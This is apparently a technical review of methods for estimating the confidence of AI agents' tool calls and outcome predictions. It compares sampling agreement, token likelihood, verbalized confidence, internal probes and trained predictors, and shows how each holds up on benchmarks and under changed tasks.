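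Agreement between samples probably does little to separate right tool calls from wrong ones because the samples can differ in only a few places. The prompt lists the available functions, and the format fixes most of the text. If a model misreads which booking the customer wants to cancel, it will probably make the same mistake in all five samples. Correct calls mostly agree too, as Bouchard and Chauhan showed by resampling single actions.

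Fixed text also makes token likelihood a weaker error signal. Suppose a cancellation call is 20 tokens long, and the model gives 19 of them probability 0.999 but one token in the booking number only 0.6. The length-normalized score is still 0.97, because it averages the uncertain token with near-certain ones such as the function name and punctuation. The sequence probability of 0.59 does reflect the uncertain token, but it also falls whenever a call has more arguments.

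Training can make a model more confident in its wrong decisions. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between calling a tool, answering directly, asking the user for information and declining. They measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the length-normalized likelihood. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy rose only from 69% to 72%, while the share of its wrong decisions with low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. Rewarding the model for assigning lower likelihood to wrong decisions than to right ones raised accuracy to 81% and separated right and wrong decisions more clearly by uncertainty. So an agent trained heavily on tool use may have less informative token probabilities than the model it started from, and its samples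 would then agree on more of its mistakes.

### Detectors that read a model's internal states

Noël and colleagues got much better results from probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal values while it writes the call. Some probes use attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) treats these weights as a graph and measures whether they are coherent or scattered. It reports that they scatter when a model hallucinates a call. Its best AUROC for separating valid from invalid calls was 0.90, for a Mistral model. Other probes use hidden states, the activations at particular positions in the call.

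On the 3-billion-parameter model, an attention probe scored 0.957 and a hidden-state probe 0.947. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a method that combines information from all 32 layers scored highest, at 0.888. At 14 billion, the attention probe led again, by 0.917 to 0.882. Noël and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a detector to fit the model's depth and attention type. Seven models is a small sample for such a rule, and a lead of 0.01 could easily be chance. The large gap between the probes and the standard signals is more convincing.

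That gap is partly due to training data, since probes learn from labelled calls while agreement and likelihood use no labels. But recalibrating agreement with the same labels wouldn't close the gap, because the calls would stay in the same order and the AUROC wouldn't change. The probes must therefore have used information that five samples of the output did not contain. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, probes of the middle layers also detected kinds of tool-calling error that were absent from their training data, so they had learned something more general than the specific errors they were trained on.

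Merging the attention and hidden-state probes never helped, but this is not evidence against a hybrid score that combines agreement, stated confidence and token likelihood. Both kinds of probe use the same forward pass and are trained on the same labels, so they may pick up the same information, whereas stated confidence draws on a partly separate assessment.

### MICE and the price of a wrong call

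MICE (model-internal confidence estimators), published in 2025, also uses intermediate layers, but it compares text instead of raw activations. A language model converts the activations of its last layer into words. MICE applies the same conversion to each earlier layer, which gives the call the model would have written if its processing had stopped there. It then measures how similar each layer's text is to the final call. A classifier trained on labelled calls converts these similarities into a probability that the call is correct. For the booking agent, the similarities would reflect whether the text from earlier layers already named booking A or changed to it only near the end.

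On a set of simulated tool calls with Llama 3 models, MICE matched or beat the other methods on a smoothed version of calibration error. But it needs access to a model's hidden states. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers therefore can't use it with models they can access only through an API.

The same work introduced a measure called expected tool-calling utility, which counts what an agent gains or loses when it uses a confidence score to decide whether to call. In a simple version, a right call earns 1, a wrong call costs $c$, and not calling earns 0. A call that is right with probability $p$ is then worth $p-c(1-p)$ on average, so the agent should make it only if

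$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

Suppose correctly cancelling a booking gains 1 point and cancelling the wrong one loses 9. The agent should then cancel only if the call has more than a 0.9 probability of being right. If 80 of 100 proposed calls are right, an agent that states 0.95 confidence in every call makes them all and loses an average of 1.0 point per call ($80-9\times20=-100$). If it instead uses a confidence score that lets through only 50 calls, 48 of them right, it gains an average of 0.30 points per proposed call ($48-9\times2=30$). An agent that never calls the tool gets 0, so an overconfident agent can do worse with the tool than without it, even when most of its calls are correct.

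### Web, phone and command-line steps

Zeng and colleagues compared all the usual signals on steps from four benchmarks: 1,009 recorded web tasks (Mind2Web), 232 tasks on live websites (Mind2Web-Live), 1,000 recorded phone tasks (AMEX) and 200 command-line tasks (InterCode-Bash). GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Next each proposed actions and then scored them. An action counted as right if it matched the reference action on recorded tasks, reached one of the task's required points on live websites, or raised the reward on the command line. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models.

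| Score | Recorded web | Live web | Phone | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| PRO, five samples | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Verbalized, given with the action | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Verbalized, after reasoning | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Critic Experience Bank | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

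Verbalized confidence given with the action beat PRO in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The comparison isn't clean, because these two methods generated their own actions and so were scored on somewhat different sets of steps.

PRO divides each sample's probability by the total for all five, rather than counting how many samples match. Zeng and colleagues call this approach brittle when the samples are nearly identical. Unless duplicates are merged first, five copies of one click at probability 0.99 each get a share of 0.2, and so do five different clicks at 0.1 each. A plain count would give 1.0 for the copies and 0.2 for the different clicks. PRO's poor results are therefore weaker evidence about agreement than those of Noël and colleagues.

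Token likelihood ranked recorded web steps backwards for all three models. Reversing the score would have given an AUROC of about 0.64, but an agent would need labelled steps to know to reverse it, and doing so on phone tasks would have been a mistake.

The best method, Critic Experience Bank, prompts a model for its confidence after showing it how similar past actions turned out. When a task ends, the model processes the whole run and judges five times whether each step was productive. The bank stores the majority verdict with the situation, the action, the feedback and the confidence given before the action. Before a new action, the model receives the most similar records, two productive and two unproductive. The booking agent might be shown two past cancellations that led to refunds and two cancellations of restricted fares that didn't.

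The records mainly improved calibration. For GPT-5.4 on recorded web tasks, removing them raised calibration error from 0.176 to 0.318 but lowered AUROC only from 0.704 to 0.672. Even without records, the same prompt ranked steps better than P(True) (AUROC 0.623) or confidence after reasoning (0.596). Showing only productive records raised calibration error to 0.241, so the records of failures also helped calibration.

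Even the improved scores were poor probability estimates. Only 19.4% of GPT-5.4's recorded web steps matched the reference, so giving every step a score of 0.194 would have produced a Brier score of 0.156. The bank's Brier score was worse, at 0.206, although its scores, unlike a constant, could rank the steps.

Zeng and colleagues also tested selective prediction by keeping only the more confident half of those steps. This raised the share of correct steps from 19.4% to 28.8% with the bank and to 21.9% with plain verbalized confidence, but lowered it to 12.4% with token likelihood. In a simulation, a perfect reviewer corrected the three least confident steps of each task. Task success rose from 2.1% to 23.7% with the bank and to 20.7% with token likelihood, compared with 34.9% if the reviewer always chose steps that were actually wrong. Most of the gain came from reviewing three steps at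 all, and the choice of score added a few points.

### Training confidence on real outcomes

One can also train the agent itself to state better confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked an agent at every step for the probability $c$ that the current run would eventually succeed. When the run ended, with $Y$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, each step earned the reward

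$$r=1-(c-Y)^2$$

Its expected value is highest when $c$ equals the true chance of success. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, running in ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, a text-based game. Hathidara first trained on recorded runs and tested on others. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those of a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length only | After training, with these factored out |
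|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence had a success rate about 4.3 times the average in all three environments, up from 1.1 to 1.6 times before training. A ratio that high is possible only where success is rare, because an average above about 23% would put the success rate of those steps over 100%. The two rightmost columns show that part of the improvement on ALFWorld and TextWorld came from the agent learning how far along it was.

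Before training, the entropy of the agent's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. Training made those probabilities much more concentrated, cutting average entropy about sixfold, and the entropy score's AUROC fell to 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop. Token probabilities also became a worse guide as training sharpened the model's choices in the tool-calling experiment with Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A ranking of signals measured before training may therefore not hold afterwards.

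Hathidara then trained the agent while it played ALFWorld, using several versions of the reward. On the first three steps of each run, where the step number barely predicts success, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence led to success 56–66% of the time, up from 49% before training and well above the average of 20%. The intervals were wide, from 39% to 75% in one case. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of that came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds, which lowered its average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

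The usefulness of a confidence gate depends on what kind of error the trained agent can recognize. Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. On ALFWorld, the agent learned to recognize hard tasks sooner, but training did not clearly improve its ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones. On TextWorld, training improved this ability in the first few steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full run. A booking agent that learned only what the ALFWorld agent did could recognize that disputes over restricted fares usually end badly and pass them to a person at the start, but its confidence would not reveal that it was about to cancel the wrong booking.

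### Why search raises confidence and code lowers it

An agent usually states its confidence after using tools, and what those tools return can mislead it. In the pilot by Xuan and colleagues, search raised Qwen2.5-3B's confidence in its wrong answers and code lowered it. Part of each change appeared as soon as the model had access to the tool, before any training. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, average confidence in wrong answers was 0.879 without tools, 0.901 when the prompt let the model search and 0.948 after reinforcement learning with search. On problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition, where the tool was a code interpreter, the corresponding figures were 0.968, 0.915 and 0.868.

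Xuan and colleagues explain the contrast by whether a tool's output can show that something is wrong. Faulty code produces an error message, so the agent learns of the problem, though code that runs can still give a wrong answer. A search nearly always returns passages, whether or not they answer the question. The agent then counts the search as diligence and mistakes passages that share words with the question for supporting evidence. On this account, the booking agent should be wary of its confidence after searching a help page for "refund", because the search will find text about refunds for almost any fare. Trying to validate the cancellation is more informative, because the tool can return "fare not refundable".

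Although search made the remaining errors harder to spot, it probably narrowed the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. With search and training, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 15.5% to 43.1%, far more than confidence did. If 0.88 was typical of the model's confidence without tools, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 0.72 on average, compared with a calibration error of 0.53 for the trained search agent.

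Xuan and colleagues also tried to reduce the overconfidence through training. One of their rewards was $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. At a stated confidence of 0, right and wrong answers both scored 0, so a model that expected to fail had little reason to keep trying. On Natural Questions, AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.941, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. A revised reward that always scored right answers higher than wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.699 and an accuracy of 45.5%. A very high AUROC may therefore come from an agent that has started to fail in ways that are easy to recognize.

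### What counts as a good step

Suppose the booking agent looks up the fare rule before it cancels, but the reference run cancelled at once. Whether the look-up counts as an error depends on whether a good step must match the reference or only be sensible. Zeng and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by rescoring the same confidences with labels from a language-model judge, which accepted exploration and alternative routes. On the recorded web and phone tasks, the judge's labels matched the original ones on 74–82% of steps, and most of the labels that differed had changed from wrong to right.

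The change reversed the order of the sampling score and verbalized confidence for GPT-5.4:

| GPT-5.4's score | AUROC, recorded web, original labels | AUROC, recorded web, judge | Calibration error, live web, original labels | Calibration error, live web, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, five samples | 0.589 | 0.480 | 0.301 | 0.697 |
| Verbalized, given with the action | 0.502 | 0.554 | 0.528 | 0.188 |

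The share of steps that were right explains the calibration figures on live websites. PRO's Brier scores there were 0.302 and 0.697, almost identical to its calibration errors. This is expected if its score stays near 0, because both measures then equal the share of steps that are right. That share apparently rose from about 30% to 70% when the judge replaced the rules, so PRO's nearly always low score went from looking fairly well calibrated to looking very badly calibrated. High stated confidences looked better calibrated under the judge for the same reason.

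Critic Experience Bank had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations under either set of labels. On recorded web tasks, its AUROC with GPT-5.4 rose from 0.704 to 0.835 under the judge's labels. The judge was also GPT-5.4 and read the agent's stated reasoning, so the same arguments may have influenced both the labels and the confidence scores. This can't explain the whole gain, since AUROC rose almost as much with Qwen3-Next, from 0.712 to 0.828.

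Hathidara uses the result of the whole run instead of judging individual steps, arguing that a long task has many valid routes. With that label, the fare look-up counts as right if the customer's request eventually succeeds and wrong if the agent later cancels the wrong booking, however sensible the look-up was. The label is more suitable for deciding whether to hand over the task than for deciding about a single call. It also does not record whether the agent correctly predicted what the look-up would return.

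## Evidence from predicted consequences checked by running the action

The most direct test of an outcome prediction is to run the action and compare the result with the prediction. Two recent studies do this for machine-learning programs, which are slow to run because each one trains a model. In one study, predictions with a higher token likelihood were right more often, and agents that trusted the confident predictions spent 30–40% less time running programs without clearly worse results. In the other, accuracy rose with the model's stated confidence. Neither study compares the signals with each other or reports calibration error.

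### Predicting what a program will print

Ko and colleagues built a world model, MLE-World, for an agent called AIDE, which enters machine-learning competitions by writing a program, running it, reading the output and revising the code. A world model estimates what an action will do without performing it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 497,056 logged runs from 17 competitions. More than half of those runs crashed, and another 7% hit the time limit.

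MLE-World receives the program, a list of installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. It first predicts the class of error, then the terminal output, the validation score (the program's own estimate of how well its model works) and whether the run will produce a file to submit.

Ko and colleagues tested MLE-World on 1,700 other programs for the same 17 competitions, none of which was detected as a near copy of a training program. A second model judged whether the predicted and real outputs would lead an agent to make the same repair or, when both showed a successful run, whether their main scores were within 15% of each other. These judgments matched human labels on 96.7% of 120 test cases. The table compares MLE-World with the better of two much larger prompted models and with a method that copies the result of the most similar training program.

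| Predictor | Terminal output right | Error class right | Validation score within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| Copied from the most similar program | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |

Part of MLE-World's lead over DeepSeek comes from information about the specific competitions. Copying an old result, which requires no model, gets the validation score right three times as often as DeepSeek does. But copying rarely gives the right cause of a crash, so MLE-World must also have learned something about how code fails.

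### What the first token covers

MLE-World's confidence, $p_{\max}$, is the probability it assigns to the most likely of its 82 error classes. Each class is a single token, so different wordings of an outcome can't split the likelihood. If the model gives 0.7 to a ValueError, 0.2 to a KeyError and 0.1 to a clean run, its confidence is 0.7 no matter how it then words the error message.

However, this score covers only the class of outcome, not the details. Two programs can both raise a ValueError, one because a table has too many columns and the other because a column contains text. Among the 230 test programs that raised one, MLE-World predicted the right class for 78.3% but the right output for only 67.2%. Over all 1,700 programs, it predicted the right class for 86.4% and the right output for 77.9%, so at least 8.5% had the right class but the wrong output. A confidence score perfectly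 calibrated for the class would therefore overestimate the probability that the output is right by 8.5 percentage points on average. Similarly, in the booking example, a score on "refund" or "no refund" would not cover the amount.

Ko and colleagues sorted the test programs into five equal groups by confidence. Accuracy rose with confidence for the error class, the terminal output and the validation score, so confidence helps to find wrong predictions. They show this in a chart and don't report an AUROC, but they do report how often MLE-World was wrong when its confidence passed certain thresholds. They counted a predicted success as wrong if the validation score was off by more than 5%, and a predicted failure as wrong if the error or its cause was wrong.

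| Predicted outcome | Threshold | Wrong among accepted predictions | Running time skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.90 | 15.5% | 67.7% |
| Success | 0.50 | 17.8% | 99.6% |
| Failure | 0.83 | 15.0% | 55.9% |
| Failure | 0.56 | 19.9% | 87.7% |

The first row shows a calibration problem. Every prediction in it had a confidence of at least 0.90, so at most 10% should have been wrong. The score also separates good from bad predictions of success rather weakly, since lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 adds only 2.3 points of error. This makes sense because the probability that a program finishes is a poor predictor of the validation score it will reach.

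For choosing programs, though, the class of outcome may be the most useful thing to know. In a separate test, Ko and colleagues took 153 points from earlier searches, each with four candidate programs. Picking at random among the candidates that MLE-World expected to work raised the share of valid submissions from 26.1% to 41.9%, and ranking those candidates by predicted validation score raised it only slightly further, to 42.5%.

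### Skipping runs when confidence is high

Ko and colleagues then added a confidence gate to five ways of searching for a good program. At each step, the agent writes four candidates and uses MLE-World's predictions to choose one or combine them into one. If confidence in the prediction for the resulting program is above the threshold, the agent skips the run and treats the predicted output as real. Regardless of confidence, the agent always runs a program whose predicted score would be a new best, since the final submission needs a real score, and never runs one that is predicted to time out.

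Each search method had 12 hours and three attempts per competition. The percentiles below are the average share of human leaderboard entries that the agent's submission beat.

| Search method | Percentile, no gate | Percentile, gate | Change (standard error) | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise one program repeatedly | 51.3 | 55.4 | +4.1 (6.4) | 31.5% |
| Compare candidates in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | +1.2 (4.1) | 34.5% |
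| Merge candidates into a new program | 47.5 | 52.1 | +4.7 (1.3) | 39.8% |
| Take the best predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | +2.7 (2.1) | 32.6% |
| Best predicted score plus uncertainty bonus | 52.1 | 51.1 | −0.9 (2.4) | 30.0% |

Only the gain from merging candidates is large compared with its standard error, and it didn't appear in an earlier set of eight-hour runs, where the gate lowered that method's percentile from 47.2 to 46.4. It is safer to conclude that the gate saved a lot of time and did no clear harm.

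The thresholds may also suit these competitions better than others, because Ko and colleagues picked them from three candidate pairs in a three-hour trial on the same 17 competitions, with one attempt at each. The trial's results were noisy, with the mean percentile for repeated revision rising from 20.9 to 47.2 when the failure threshold dropped from 0.83 to 0.56.

It is also unclear how much of the time saved depends on confidence. All five methods used a threshold of 0.50 for predicted successes, which skipped nearly all of their running time on the test programs. Successful programs ran for a median of 115 seconds, against 3 seconds for failures. So for the runs that contribute most to the total time, the gate acts almost like a rule that skips every program expected to finish without setting a new best.

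Ko and colleagues compared the confidence gate with one that made optional runs at random, half of the time. They did this in eight-hour trials of a single method, taking the best predicted score:

| Gate | Running time per trial | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.10 hours | 39.5 |
| Random | 5.54 hours | 47.4 |
| Confidence | 4.49 hours | 47.2 |

The confidence gate used 19% less running time than the random gate, but both raised the percentile by about the same amount compared with no gate. The improvement therefore probably came from having time to try more programs rather than from choosing the right runs to skip. The trials used different random seeds, so this comparison is rough. The random gate also ignored the predicted outcome, so it was as likely to make a long successful run as a short failing one. A gate that used the predicted class but ignored its probability would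 be a better test of what confidence adds.

### Three competitions outside the training data

On 300 programs from three held-out competitions, MLE-World predicted 53.3% of outputs correctly, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek. Its accuracy on the error class fell from 86.4% to 60.3%, below DeepSeek's 63.7%. This drop matters for the gate because its confidence is a probability for the error class.

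Ko and colleagues report no confidence results for these three competitions. If confidence fell along with accuracy, a gate would run more programs and save less time, but do little harm. If confidence stayed around 0.86, the average for a calibrated score on the familiar competitions, it would exceed accuracy by about 26 percentage points and the agent would act on many wrong predictions.

### Stated confidence in which program will do better

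Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested a simpler prediction with models not specially trained for it. The model reads a competition's description, a report on its data and two programs, and predicts which program will score higher. The prompt asks for brief reasoning, then the choice and an optional confidence number, so the signal is verbalized confidence given in the same reply as the answer.

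The test used 18,438 pairs of programs from 26 competitions. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning was right on 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 on 58.8%. Guessing would get 50%, and always picking the more complex program got 50.8%. In a comparison of different inputs, adding the report on the data to the code and task description raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.3%.

On a smaller set of 2,292 pairs, accuracy rose with stated confidence. Zheng and colleagues call this robust calibration, but the claim rests on a chart, and a rising curve mainly shows that confidence ranks predictions by how likely they are to be right. A model that was right 55% of the time when it stated 0.8 and 65% of the time when it stated 0.9 would also produce a rising curve, despite being far too confident at both levels.

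Results for single competitions suggest that calibration varied. DeepSeek was right on only 38.7% of 275 pairs of programs in a competition to predict forest cover, and on 43.9% of 239 pairs in one to predict the popularity of pet photos. If its confidence was always at least 0.5, as it should be when it can choose either program, it was overconfident by an average of at least 11 percentage points in the first competition and 6 in the second. The 275 pairs come from 24 programs, so these accuracies are less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

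Zheng and colleagues also built an agent, ForeAgent, that writes ten candidate programs per step, compares them in pairs with a confidence gate at 0.7, and runs the winner. Over five competitions, it beat 73.9% of human entrants, compared with 69.5% for plain AIDE. About four fifths of that gain came from one competition, on spotting cacti in aerial photos. The published ablation varies how many programs the agent runs per step but not the confidence threshold, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

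### Several trained predictors instead of repeated samples

Sampling one model ten times shows how it spreads probability over outcomes. Training several predictors separately can instead show where the training data was consistent with different conclusions. A predictor could give the same forecast on every run and still disagree with another trained on the same records.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedSkills*, used three such predictors to choose robot actions. A robot-control model, which stayed fixed, proposes five actions. Each predictor forecasts how the scene will change after each action, as a numerical summary of the image, and scores the result. With $\bar{s}^k$ for the mean of the three scores for action $k$ and $\sigma^k$ for their standard deviation, the basic rating is

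$$b^k=\bar{s}^k-\sigma^k$$

Suppose the three predictors score one action 0.08, 0.08 and 0.02, and all score another action 0.05. The first action has the higher mean, 0.06, but subtracting its standard deviation of 0.028 lowers its rating to 0.032, so the robot takes the second. The full system adds a small correction from a classifier that compares the predicted effects of each action with those of the control model's first choice.

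The robot uses disagreement among its three predictors to help rank actions, not to flag a forecast as wrong, and it still acts if they disagree about all five options. The full system raised success from 76.3% to 78.6% on 2,500 simulated manipulation episodes, turning 213 failures into successes and 154 successes into failures. On 1,800 tasks from another benchmark, it raised success from 33.9% to 36.8%. These rates measure the effect of the whole selection rule, not how well disagreement detects a bad forecast.

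KeyStone, which uses only the agreement among proposed actions and predicts no consequences, reached 78.2% in the first test, almost as good as the full system. It gained much less in the second test, where it reached 34.6%. Agreement among proposals can therefore sometimes provide most of the benefit of three trained predictors.

Ko and colleagues reward uncertainty, whereas EmbodiedSkills penalizes it. They rate a program by its predicted improvement over the best real score so far, as a fraction of that score, plus a multiple of $1-p_{\max}$. Suppose the best score is 0.80, and one candidate has a predicted score of 0.82 at confidence 0.99 and another 0.81 at confidence 0.90. With a weight of 0.5, their ratings are $0.025+0.005=0.030$ and $0.0125+0.05=0.0625$, so the agent picks the less certain one. The difference makes sense because the programming agent learns from a surprising run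 and rarely loses more than time, while a robot that drops an object may fail the task.

Three separately trained refund predictors for the booking agent might disagree about an unusual fare even if a single predictor is always confident about it. But if all three learned from records made before the airline changed its rules, they would probably all predict a refund. Wang and colleagues' predictors share their training data and the models that encode images and text, so they can also share errors.

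### Choosing a threshold from costs

The cost rule that gave the booking agent its 0.9 threshold also works for programs. Suppose that acting on a wrong prediction wastes two hours and that running the program takes half an hour. If the prediction is right with probability $p$, running is cheaper than trusting it when

$$2(1-p)>0.5,\quad\text{that is, when } p<0.75$$

In general, if a run costs $r$ and a wrong prediction costs $w$, the agent should run the program when $p<1-r/w$.

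This rule needs calibrated scores. The table shows an example with 100 predictions, of which 60 are right 90% of the time and 40 are right 60% of the time. A gate at 0.75 is applied to three sets of confidence scores that rank the predictions identically, each with an AUROC of 0.71.

| Confidence in the two groups | What the agent does | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 | Trusts the 60, runs the 40 | 32 hours |
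| 0.98 and 0.85 | Trusts all 100 | 44 hours |
| 0.70 and 0.40 | Runs all 100 | 50 hours |

Someone with enough labelled runs could fix the last two cases by moving the threshold to a point between the two groups. Ko and colleagues did something similar when they measured error rates at several thresholds.

The final thresholds are hard to explain by running time and the time lost to mistakes alone. At the median running times, a threshold of 0.50 for predicted successes would suit calibrated scores if a mistake wasted about 230 seconds, which is plausible. For predicted failures, the threshold of 0.56 that several methods used would suit calibrated scores if a mistake wasted about 7 seconds. That seems too short, because an agent that wrongly expects a crash may spend a whole step repairing a program that works.

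The rule also assumes that a run settles the matter. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the validation scores from real runs identified the program with the better final test score only 72.2% of the time. If a run gives the right answer with probability $q$, and acting on a wrong answer costs the same either way, the agent should run when

$$p<q-\frac{r}{w}$$

With $q=0.722$ and the same costs, the threshold falls to 0.47. Confidence in a choice between two programs should be at least 0.5, so running them to decide would never be worthwhile at these costs.

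### The missing three-way comparison

MLE-World uses only token likelihood, and Zheng and colleagues use only verbalized confidence, so neither study can show which of the three signals best detects a wrong outcome prediction, or whether a hybrid score would do better. Comparing their results doesn't answer these questions either, because the models and the predictions differ.

MLE-World's test set would suit a matched comparison, since the real result of every program is already known. Its predictions have a median length of 160 tokens, so ten samples would take little time compared with a training run. Measuring agreement only on the error class would give a noisier version of the probability that MLE-World already uses. Agreement on the full output could add information, because samples that all predict a ValueError may still disagree about its cause. Verbalized confidence would be harder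 to include, because Ko and colleagues trained the model to write four fixed fields without reasoning. Someone would have to train it to state a confidence as well, or ask another model to rate its predictions.

A comparison on programs wouldn't show whether the results hold for ordinary tool calls. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is closer to that setting, with models that predict the responses of tools, search engines, terminals and apps. Its benchmark uses recorded interactions, and a judge grades each prediction against the real response on five dimensions. Researchers would need to convert those grades to right or wrong before computing an AUROC. Recorded interactions would also suit the booking agent, which can't cancel a customer's flight just to test a prediction. A model could predict the result of each past cancellation from what the agent knew beforehand, and researchers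 could compare that prediction with the airline system's response.

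## Evidence from changed tasks, tools and domains

A confidence score can work well on the cases a developer used to choose it and much worse on others. In tests on agents, a score fitted on one benchmark worked about as well on similar ones, but on harder science questions it detected failures no better than average token likelihood, which needs no fitting. The fitted score doesn't use sampling agreement or verbalized confidence, so these tests don't show how well hybrid scores would work. The closest evidence on hybrids comes from a reasoning model without tools, where a hybrid's advantage over verbalized confidence was only about half as large on unfamiliar kinds of question.

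### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Suppose a developer uses airline cancellations to choose a score threshold for the booking agent, and the agent then starts to handle hotels. The agent may make more mistakes, the score may stop ranking right predictions above wrong ones, or the score may no longer match how often predictions are right, even if the ranking still holds. These failures can occur together, but they need different fixes.

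When accuracy falls, the error rate among predictions accepted by a confidence gate can rise even if the score ranks predictions as well as before. Suppose the gate accepts 90% of right predictions and 30% of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 airline predictions are right, it accepts 72 right and 6 wrong, an error rate of 8%. If only 40 of 100 hotel predictions are right, it accepts 36 right and 18 wrong, an error rate of 33%. AUROC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how many predictions are right.

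Calibration does change. Let $p$ be the chance that a prediction with a given score was right on the old cases. If overall accuracy moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and nothing else about the scores changes, the new chance $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

When accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, the odds of a correct prediction shrink by a factor of six, so a score that used to indicate a 90% chance of being correct now indicates a 60% chance. The developer can correct this with an estimate of the new accuracy, which takes relatively few labelled cases. MLE-World's accuracy also fell on unfamiliar competitions, but we can't tell whether its ranking failed too because we have no confidence results for them.

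Changing the threshold cannot fix a score that fails to rank correct predictions above wrong ones. Suppose a hybrid score gives equal weight to sample agreement and verbalized confidence. The agent then gets a new hotel tool called "cancel_and_refund" that refunds only flexible rates. The tool's name suggests that every cancellation is refunded, so the samples now agree on many wrong predictions. The table gives average scores.

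| Score | Airline, right | Airline, wrong | Hotel, right | Hotel, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Equal-weight hybrid | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The gap between the hybrid's average scores for right and wrong predictions shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05. A threshold of 0.7 separated the two averages for airlines, but the average score for wrong predictions is now above it. Verbalized confidence alone still has a gap of 0.20, so adding agreement now makes the signal worse. As a rough guide, if every score varied normally around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, the hybrid's AUROC would fall from 0.98 to 0.64, while that of verbalized confidence would stay at 0.92.

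The result also depends on the weights. With BSDetector's weights of 0.7 for agreement and 0.3 for self-assessment, the hotel averages would be 0.83 for right predictions and 0.84 for wrong ones, so the hybrid would score wrong predictions slightly higher. Real agents can show larger reversals, as Qwen2.5-7B's action-set agreement did between telecom and airline tasks.

### A score fitted to whole agent runs

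Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tested directly whether a fitted score transfers between tasks for agents. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, computes 48 features from the token probabilities of a complete run. Some features describe how confidence changes from step to step, and others how much it varies within a step. The rest cover the first and last steps and the shape of the run, such as its number of steps. With $x$ for the features, $w$ for their fitted weights, $b$ for a constant and $\sigma$ for the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the confidence is

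$$C=\sigma(w^{\top}x+b)$$

Most of the agents answered questions by writing Python code that could call tools such as web search. A language-model judge labelled each final answer right or wrong and agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time. The method therefore predicts whether a finished run succeeded, and most of its features would not have their final values before the agent takes an action.

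The next table compares AUROCs when Zhang and colleagues fitted and tested the score on separate runs of the same benchmark. SimpleQA has short factual questions, GPQA has graduate-level science questions (here without answer options) and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has very hard expert questions. The results are for a version of the score that drops the less useful features.

| Benchmark | Verbalized confidence | Token likelihood, last step | Token likelihood, whole run | Holistic Trajectory Calibration |
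|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.692 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.593 | 0.614 | 0.649 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.614 | 0.604 | 0.551 | 0.644 |

The fitted score beats the best simple signal by 0.03 to 0.06 on all three. Zhang and colleagues then fitted it on one benchmark and applied it to others without refitting. The table compares these transferred scores with scores fitted on the target benchmark. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need several implied steps, MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and MATH500 has competition maths problems.

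| Fitted on | Tested on | AUROC, fitted on target | AUROC, transferred | Calibration error, fitted on target | Calibration error, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.729 | 0.732 | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.055 | 0.064 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.706 | 0.629 | 0.102 | 0.304 |
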